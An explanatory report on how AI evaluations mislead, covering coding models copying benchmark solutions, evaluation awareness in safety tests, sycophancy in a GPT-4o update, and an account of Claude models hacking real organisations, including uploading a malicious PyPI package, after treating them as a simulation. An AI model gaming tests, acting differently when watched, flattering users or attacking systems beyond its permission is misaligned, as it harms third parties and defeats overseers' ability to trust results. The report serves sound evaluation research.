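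Copying helped less than the 63% suggests. The copied solutions accounted for about 55 points of the score, but the score fell by only 14 when copying became much harder, so Opus could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without the answer. A model can therefore copy often without gaining much. VentureBeat reported that the data company Datacurve had flagged more than 12% of the reviewed attempts by the older Opus 4.6 as cheating, yet Jain found that its score fell by less than a point under the restrictions. Datacurve makes a rival test, DeepSWE, so it had a commercial reason to look for faults in SWE-Bench Pro.

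The restrictions lowered some models' scores more than others, enough to reverse rankings. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's own Composer 2.5 was just ahead of GPT-5.4 without them, by 79.2% to 79.0%, but GPT-5.4 led by 75.2% to 71.6% with them. Composer also had the largest drop of the models compared on SWE-Bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so it is unlikely that Cursor designed the study to flatter its own model. Some of the lost points may not have come from copying, because the restrictions may also have blocked legitimate research. Telling a model to keep working without stopping also led to more attempts to find an answer to copy.

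In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), researchers at three Chinese institutions reported a similar effect. One of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points after they closed the benchmark's leaks.

Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from project history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and at least 64 on the other tests in the index. Copying by its rivals doesn't by itself explain that low score, and DeepSWE has different tasks, so the new ranking may partly reflect which tasks each model is good at.

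Copying can also mislead a lab during training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a reinforcement learning run at the AI company Poolside that improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, reaching about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. Other benchmarks had not moved, so the evaluators suspected a fault, and they found project history left in the test environment. A lab that tracked only one coding benchmark could have mistaken the jump for a breakthrough.

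Tests that accept wrong solutions raise scores even if the model never looks for an answer. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* compared 134 models' results on SWE-bench Verified tasks that people had rated as equally difficult. Models scored about 14 points higher on tasks with exploitable tests. The 95% range of 11.8 to 16.5 points is probably too narrow because it accounts for variation between models but not between tasks. All the models faced the same 49 tasks, of which only about 14 were exploitable, so another sample of tasks could give a noticeably different gap.

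### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. This matters most for safety tests, where a model that behaves well only when it detects those signs will score as safer than it is in ordinary use.

Anthropic publishes estimates of how common this is. To produce them, an investigator examines signs of the model's internal state in each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness appears to have influenced a particular choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the results from the company's November system card:

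| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures come from transcripts of staged safety tests, so they don't show how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. cheema also complains that the system card includes little about whether awareness of being tested made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't adjust the safety results for the effect.

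Reading what a model writes isn't enough to detect whether it is aware of being tested. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of this awareness, which the models did not always put into words. It also found that reasoning about graders became more common during training and was rarer in deployment than in testing. To estimate the effect of the awareness, Anthropic suppressed its internal signs, which changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks.

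Chinese models show the same trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that their evaluation awareness rose within a few months from almost nothing to nearly the level of US models.

Awareness of being tested can lower a model's score as well as raise it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In the tests, agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. Telling a model that it was taking a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective changed its score substantially, and telling it a wrong objective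 changed the score in the opposite direction.

A small outside experiment fits this explanation. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). Because the line also revealed what the benchmark measured, the experiment resembles OpenAI's tests of stated objectives. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

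### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. It had asked several Claude models to find hidden information on a fictional company's computers. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In four incidents, models broke into real organisations' systems. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

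Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. The company then considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation and the discovery of the fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

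To test those statements, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident with changed evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real than the model had been during the task. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless about the harm this could cause.

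The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it didn't have permission. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised the systems were real, but it continued in most reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not led it to expect misconduct this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the environment was real. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always said, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The lower rate is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how often the models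 would take such actions on systems they had good reason to think were real.

### What the defences cost

Private tasks are the simplest protection against contamination. Artificial Analysis, for example, tests models on 657 unpublished tasks from AutomationBench, a benchmark of office work. But outsiders can't check questions they can't see, and public scrutiny exposed many of the faults in Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to the company that runs it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that companies serving their own models can collect every prompt those models receive in the arena. A private test stays private only if companies agree not to keep or use the questions.

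Writing new questions avoids this problem, but the new test may be easier or harder than the old one. A lab can estimate the difference by running several old models on both versions, which adds to the cost. It can also reserve a small set of tasks for checking only the model it finally chooses, but everyday comparisons then become noisier because they use fewer tasks.

Sealing the test environment stops an agent from looking up solutions, but real programmers use the web all the time. Cursor's restricted setup lets the agent download only software packages, so it tests a slightly artificial kind of programming. Cursor prefers tasks from private code, where the solutions are not public and agents can therefore keep their usual tools.

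Artificial Analysis leaves the internet on for FrontierCode and gives no credit for a solution that the agent looked up. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a model grader reads the full transcript of every successful attempt. An agent can still get credit if it reads a software library's documentation, or if it searches for the solution, finds nothing and then solves the task itself. A copied answer earns zero, even if the agent rewords it. Leaving the internet on keeps the test realistic, but the lab must pay for the reviews and accept some wrong verdicts. A model's reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the systems were simulated.

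Awareness is harder to prevent, because a model can learn about tests in general without seeing a specific one. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes removing information about specific evaluations and monitoring methods from the training data of potentially dangerous models. The argument is mainly conceptual, and Cam wants more experiments before formally recommending the proposal. Such a filter could make a model less useful to researchers who design evaluations. OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between its safety tests and real use, which requires finding decisions in real use similar enough to those in the tests.

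## Release decisions, live testing and failures that internal evaluation missed

When a new version of Heron is ready to ship, its builders have several kinds of evidence but no single score that combines them. Its benchmark scores may be a point higher and its safety tests may have found no problems, while two of the eight people who spent the week talking to it have doubts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided whether to release a new ChatGPT model. It tested each candidate on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness with offline evals, which use stored prompts and involve no real users. Experienced model designers also spent a lot of time talking to the model, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that the other tests missed. If the model also passed its safety tests, a small number of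 users got it in an A/B test.

Bad results on the safety tests could stop a launch. These tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results mainly to track progress, so a bad score didn't require a delay.

Anthropic's process is similar. Its engineers run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then release a change to small "canary" groups before everyone else gets it, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025).

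### What an A/B test can show

In an A/B test, software assigns users at random to the old or new version of the model. The two groups then differ only by chance, so a large enough difference in how they react must come from the model. Offline evaluations can't provide this evidence, because their prompts are only a guess at what users will ask.

The groups can also be large enough to detect small differences. Suppose 50,000 people use each version of Heron, and 4% of them give the old version at least one thumbs-down, compared with 3.7% for the new. The standard error of the difference is about 0.12 points, so a gap of 0.3 points is convincing. The lab should count users rather than clicks, because one annoyed person can click many times.

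OpenAI's A/B tests recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. All of these are ambiguous. Someone who sends the model three more messages may be enjoying the conversation or may still be waiting for a correct answer. A user whose bad business plan gets warm praise may well click thumbs-up, and the test will end before the business fails.

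Rare harms hardly affect the averages. If the new version encourages a dangerous plan for one user in 10,000, the test group will include about five such people, and some of them will be pleased with the answer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in April 2025, so the same rate would affect 50,000 people a week.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. For each one, researchers tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into a single model.

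The April 2025 update to GPT-4o was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Testing changes one at a time, as in many ablations, can miss a fault that appears only in combination.

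The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model and probably did. But OpenAI had used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to help judge it, so raters' preference for pleasing answers affected the training and the evaluation alike. The good result therefore partly confirmed that the training had worked as intended.

Some of the expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and were mainly concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while, and its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on the model, but none of this work had led to a test required before launch. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' vague objection and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

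The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as OpenAI had expected. Late that night the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. This change reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that OpenAI released the update prematurely. It also cites a post by Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update had launched with a system message with unintended effects. This explanation differs from the one about rewards, but both could be true. The quick improvement on Sunday night shows that the prompt could change the behaviour substantially, though a new prompt can also hide a fault from training.

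### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. In a longer account, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would hold back a model if indirect measures or testers' impressions raised concerns, even if the A/B results were favourable. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to explain even small updates and their known limitations. Willison (2025) considered this last promise the most significant, since OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance.

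There is some evidence that sycophancy became less common. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, an entry in a tracker of published results, lists preliminary figures for GPT-5's main model, with the prevalence of sycophancy falling by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI was therefore using live tests to measure sycophancy, which it had failed to measure in April. These are relative falls, so they don't show how much sycophancy remained. A drop of 69% could take the rate from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%.

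A lab can reduce a known fault without getting better at finding new ones. The best sign of progress in finding new faults is OpenAI's 2026 staff trial of its model for long-running tasks. The trial revealed failures that the evals had missed while few people were exposed to them, though it was not the public test that OpenAI had proposed.

### Claude's server faults in 2025

Anthropic's two postmortems deal mainly with faults in the software around a model. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude had got worse. At first, Anthropic found it hard to tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month and found three separate bugs.

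The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. From 5 August, it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and in the worst hour, two days later, 16% of requests were affected. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might get a Thai word in the middle of the answer, or code with an obvious syntax error.

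The third bug was harder to find. Claude picks each token at random from the likelier ones, and because the model is too large for one chip, the software has to compare probabilities across several. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, which could produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token was then sometimes dropped from the choice. Engineers had worked around one symptom in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

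Anthropic admits that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a corrupted step may not change the final result. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

An ordinary eval had little chance of detecting the first bug. Suppose a model passes 80% of tasks normally and 40% on the wrong server, and each task takes one request. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the average score falls by about 0.3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, a lab would need about 245,000 independent trials before the fault and another 245,000 during it. If 16% of requests went to the wrong server, the score would fall by 6.4 points, and about 600 trials before and 600 during the fault would be enough, but only if the lab ran them on the servers that customers were using.

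For affected users, the loss was much larger than the average loss. Once a conversation went to the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. Some people therefore consistently got worse answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, so the bad answers were harder to reproduce.

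Anthropic responded by building evals that could more reliably distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones. It also said it would run quality evals continuously on its production systems.

### Claude Code in 2026

Complaints returned in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in Claude Code and related products. Once again, neither the company's evals nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first.

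On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Internal tests had correctly shown that medium effort was much faster and slightly less intelligent, but the company misjudged how users would weigh speed against intelligence. It told them how to raise the setting, but most kept the default, and on 7 April it reversed the change.

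On 26 March engineers changed the software to make old sessions cheaper to resume. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once. A bug made it repeat the deletion at every later turn, which left Claude with no record of why it had made its edits. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug, and two unrelated experiments in the product helped to hide it. An eval that opens a fresh session for every task, which is normally good practice, would also have missed it, because the bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity.

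The third change came with the launch of Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The new model was wordy, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers deleted lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evals. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

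A lab can easily miss a loss of that size. If two prompts give different results on 10% of tasks, a lab needs about 860 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop. A lab that tests many lines on many evals can also easily find such a drop by chance, and Anthropic gives no margin of error. Both models showed the drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although they were tested on the same eval. Since Anthropic would lose almost nothing by deleting a line, it had good reason to act before it was certain.

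The company now runs a broad set of evals on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make the model less intelligent also get a longer trial period and a gradual release. The company plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version, because many had been using a version for testing new features.

InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who felt it was deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark scores obtained with an older one. The user had a point, because a published score measures a particular combination of model, prompt and settings. Customers can't tell whether the score still applies unless the company announces such changes.

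### Do better scores save people time?

Even a faultless release may help customers less than its scores suggest. In 2025 METR tested this in a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers then recorded how long each task took.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%, at a time when coding scores were rising quickly. A separate METR study suggests one reason. METR (2025) gave agents 18 real tasks from two large projects, and the agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was of poor quality. Such code would pass a benchmark even though a developer would have to spend time repairing it.

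METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect.

METR considers these results unreliable, chiefly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without it. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to define.

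A study can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. If AI saves 5% of the time on 70% of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other 30%, and all the tasks are equally long, the average saving is 21.5%. A developer who submits only the first group will appear to save 5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low.

A reanalysis is consistent with this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers made these predictions before they knew which group a task would be in, so the assignment could not have influenced their predictions.

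In its February progress report, METR (2026) interprets its data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially. That is probably right, but the conclusion rests heavily on interviews and on what is known about the missing tasks, because the measured times alone are weak evidence. The first trial remains a clear case in which benchmark scores had risen but skilled people saved no time, though it can't establish whether that is still true of much stronger models.

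### Counting finished research tasks

Labs can also measure what their own staff get done with AI. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished delegated research tasks without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46%, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

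These tasks are real work, which is an advantage over any benchmark. But researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so the 46% is not the share of OpenAI's research that agents can do. Their choices also changed between March and October, and OpenAI acknowledges that better delegation could explain part of the rise.

That effect can be large, because success rates vary widely between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and both rates stayed the same, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 39% of tasks would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI could check for this by applying October's success rates to March's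 mix of tasks.

Selection can also make the agents look worse, because researchers may give them harder work as they come to trust them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold between January and June. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

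The scoring method matters too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from September, explains that an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and that the analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If the November estimate did the same, it could be far from the true success rate. For example, if 300 of 1,000 tasks had no clear outcome and agents succeeded at 322 of the other 700, the reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The September report also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so "unaided" is an important condition.

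Some of OpenAI's other measures track activity more than results. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. An agent that gets stuck and runs all night would raise both figures. The number of requests for help may be more informative, though it is a less direct measure. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and a team that used to hold office hours for troubleshooting has stopped. People presumably find the agents' answers good enough to stop asking colleagues.

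Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates the share of the company's AI research that AI performs. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate, so bias towards its own work could affect the result.

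### When a tester objects

Whether a lab should stop a launch whenever an experienced tester feels uneasy, as one might conclude from GPT-4o, depends on how often testers are right. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers object to 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 6 faulty ones and 18 sound ones, so a quarter of their objections would be right.

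If the suspected fault is sycophancy, good A/B results may strengthen the case against launching. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the testers are right, and that a sycophantic update does well in 80% of A/B tests and a sound one in 60%. A good result then raises that chance to 31%. OpenAI treated its users' approval as evidence against the testers' unease, although flattery could have caused both.

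If an objection has a 31% chance of being right, most objections are still false alarms, and the people who raise them are fallible too. Dubois described how people at OpenAI swing between enthusiasm and doubt about each model. METR found that developers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can be quite unreliable. Even the testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o were mostly worried about its style.

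A short delay is therefore usually a better response than a veto. The lab can ask the testers for the conversations that bothered them, then have other people compare the old and new versions on similar prompts without knowing which is which. For GPT-4o, a few hundred prompts in which the user proposes something foolish might have shown the difference. Those prompts would also have given the lab the test it lacked, which it could reuse on every later version. If the testers can't produce an example and nobody else sees a difference, the case for launching is stronger. When the possible harm is severe, a lab may reasonably wait longer, since delaying 18 sound updates by a few days could do less harm than releasing 6 faulty ones to hundreds of millions of people.

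Users' complaints deserve similar treatment. Claude's users were right in both 2025 and 2026, but Chen and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena that people also become harsher about models that haven't changed. Anthropic says users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples helped it find the faults in Claude Code. But careful use can still miss problems, and weeks of internal testing didn't reveal the one with Anthropic's word limits, which Anthropic found only with a wider set of evals.

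## Checking a lab's measurements from outside

Suppose the lab that built Heron reports that it passes 80% of the tasks in a public coding benchmark, and an independent testing company runs the same benchmark and gets 72%. Two honest testers can easily get scores this far apart, although the lab may have exaggerated.

### Why honest testers get different scores

A benchmark fixes the tasks and usually the grader, but each tester still chooses the prompt, the scaffold, the reasoning effort and the number of attempts. Heron's builders know which instructions and answer formats the model saw in training, and they will use them. The testing company wants one setup for every model it compares, so Heron may lose points for reasons that have little to do with programming. Interconnects' *Building on evaluation quicksand*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, describes this as a regular handicap for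 open models, because outsiders usually test them with setups that don't closely match their training. The lab may also run Heron at its highest reasoning effort, while the testing company, which pays for every token, may pick a cheaper setting.

Even "five attempts" can be scored in several ways. Suppose Heron has a 60% chance of getting a question right each time. Averaging five attempts gives an expected score of 60%, the same as a single attempt but with less noise. If the tester counts the question as correct when at least three of the five attempts are right, the expected score is 68%. If one right answer is enough, it is 99%.

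Testers also leave out different tasks. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and reported 74.9%. The score on all 500 would have been between 71.5%, if the model had failed every missing task, and 76.1%, if it had passed them all. Anthropic has changed its method from one model to the next. It tested Claude 4 with reasoning turned off and Opus 4.6 with it on, and averaged 5 trials for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7. A chart of these scores therefore compares setups as well as models.

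Outsiders can seldom fully explain why two scores for the same model differ. They can explain Claude Opus 4.5's scores of 42% and 95% on CORE-Bench, but only because the benchmark's developers published both results and explained that most of the difference came from the scaffold. More often, according to Interconnects, labs publish their scores but not all the prompts and settings they used. The company that got 72% for Heron could try other settings until it got closer to 80%, but it wouldn't know whether the lab had used the same ones.

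### What a lab gets to choose

Even if everyone used the same settings, the lab would still decide which tests to run, which results to publish and when to stop. These choices can mislead readers even when every published number is correct. Suppose a new version of Heron is exactly as good as the old one, and the lab compares them on 20 benchmarks, each with a standard error of 2 points for the difference. If the lab publishes only the eight benchmarks on which the new version did best, the new version will appear to lead by about 1.9 points on average. Companies that tested many private variants in Chatbot Arena and published one had a similar advantage.

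Choosing when to stop testing based on the results can mislead in the same way. Suppose the lab runs its tasks in five equal batches, checks the results so far for a statistically significant difference after each batch, and stops as soon as it finds one. If the two versions are equally good, it will still find a difference about 14% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Debugging may be the most common source of this bias. Engineers look for a broken grader or a crashed server when a score is disappointing, but they are more likely to put a high score in the announcement. As a result, they fix the faults that lower scores and keep many of the faults that raise them, even if nobody means to mislead.

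Labs have good reasons to do much of the measuring themselves. According to Interconnects, they adapt their evals to reduce noise when comparing training runs, so a lab's version of a benchmark can come to differ from everyone else's for purely technical reasons. Secret tests also stay useful longer because other developers can't train on them.

Only the lab has its unreleased models, its training data and the records of how its staff use AI. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, included results for an unreleased model it called Model 2. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Someone who tested only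 released models could not have discovered either result.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR saw some of this internal evidence between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when it examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

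The main benchmark measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

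Anthropic had published a lower figure, about 1.7, for the same index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, attributes METR's higher estimate of 1.9 to the newer internal models it included. The outside estimate made the lab's progress look faster than the lab's own figure did.

The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A less flattering possibility is that Anthropic focuses more on the benchmarks in its own index, which would raise its recent scores. The ratio also depends on the earlier rate used for comparison. In the example above, if 10 points a year had been an unusually slow period and the normal rate was 13, the ratio would be about 1.5.

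Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for the training runs.

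METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bases its conclusion partly on evidence that METR could not publish. It explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's list of what it saw but could not describe includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers can therefore examine the argument from the index but have to trust METR about much of the rest. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the information was commercially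 sensitive.

Anthropic also controlled part of what METR could investigate. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed this, and that a member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR admitted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Readers can take that pressure into account because METR disclosed it, though the pressure remains.

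METR's access also let it compare a public statement with the private analysis behind it. In its August risk report, Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

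Anthropic's public statement was strictly accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but only someone with the private version could see how close the estimate was to 2. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

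METR had been more critical of Anthropic's February report. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It objected in particular to a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, which it thought gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

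### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the company is still training it or using it internally. The risk also depends on the company's precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and nobody can test those by sending the model questions. Apollo Research therefore wants *embedded* evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

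Anthropic announced such an arrangement on 15 October 2026. Six METR staff get company hardware, desk space and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. METR publishes its risk assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the information and share their reasoned conclusions. It also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

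METR began its acceleration study two months before this announcement, and Anthropic redacted most of the study's best evidence. The next assessments will show whether "narrow" redactions leave readers more to check.

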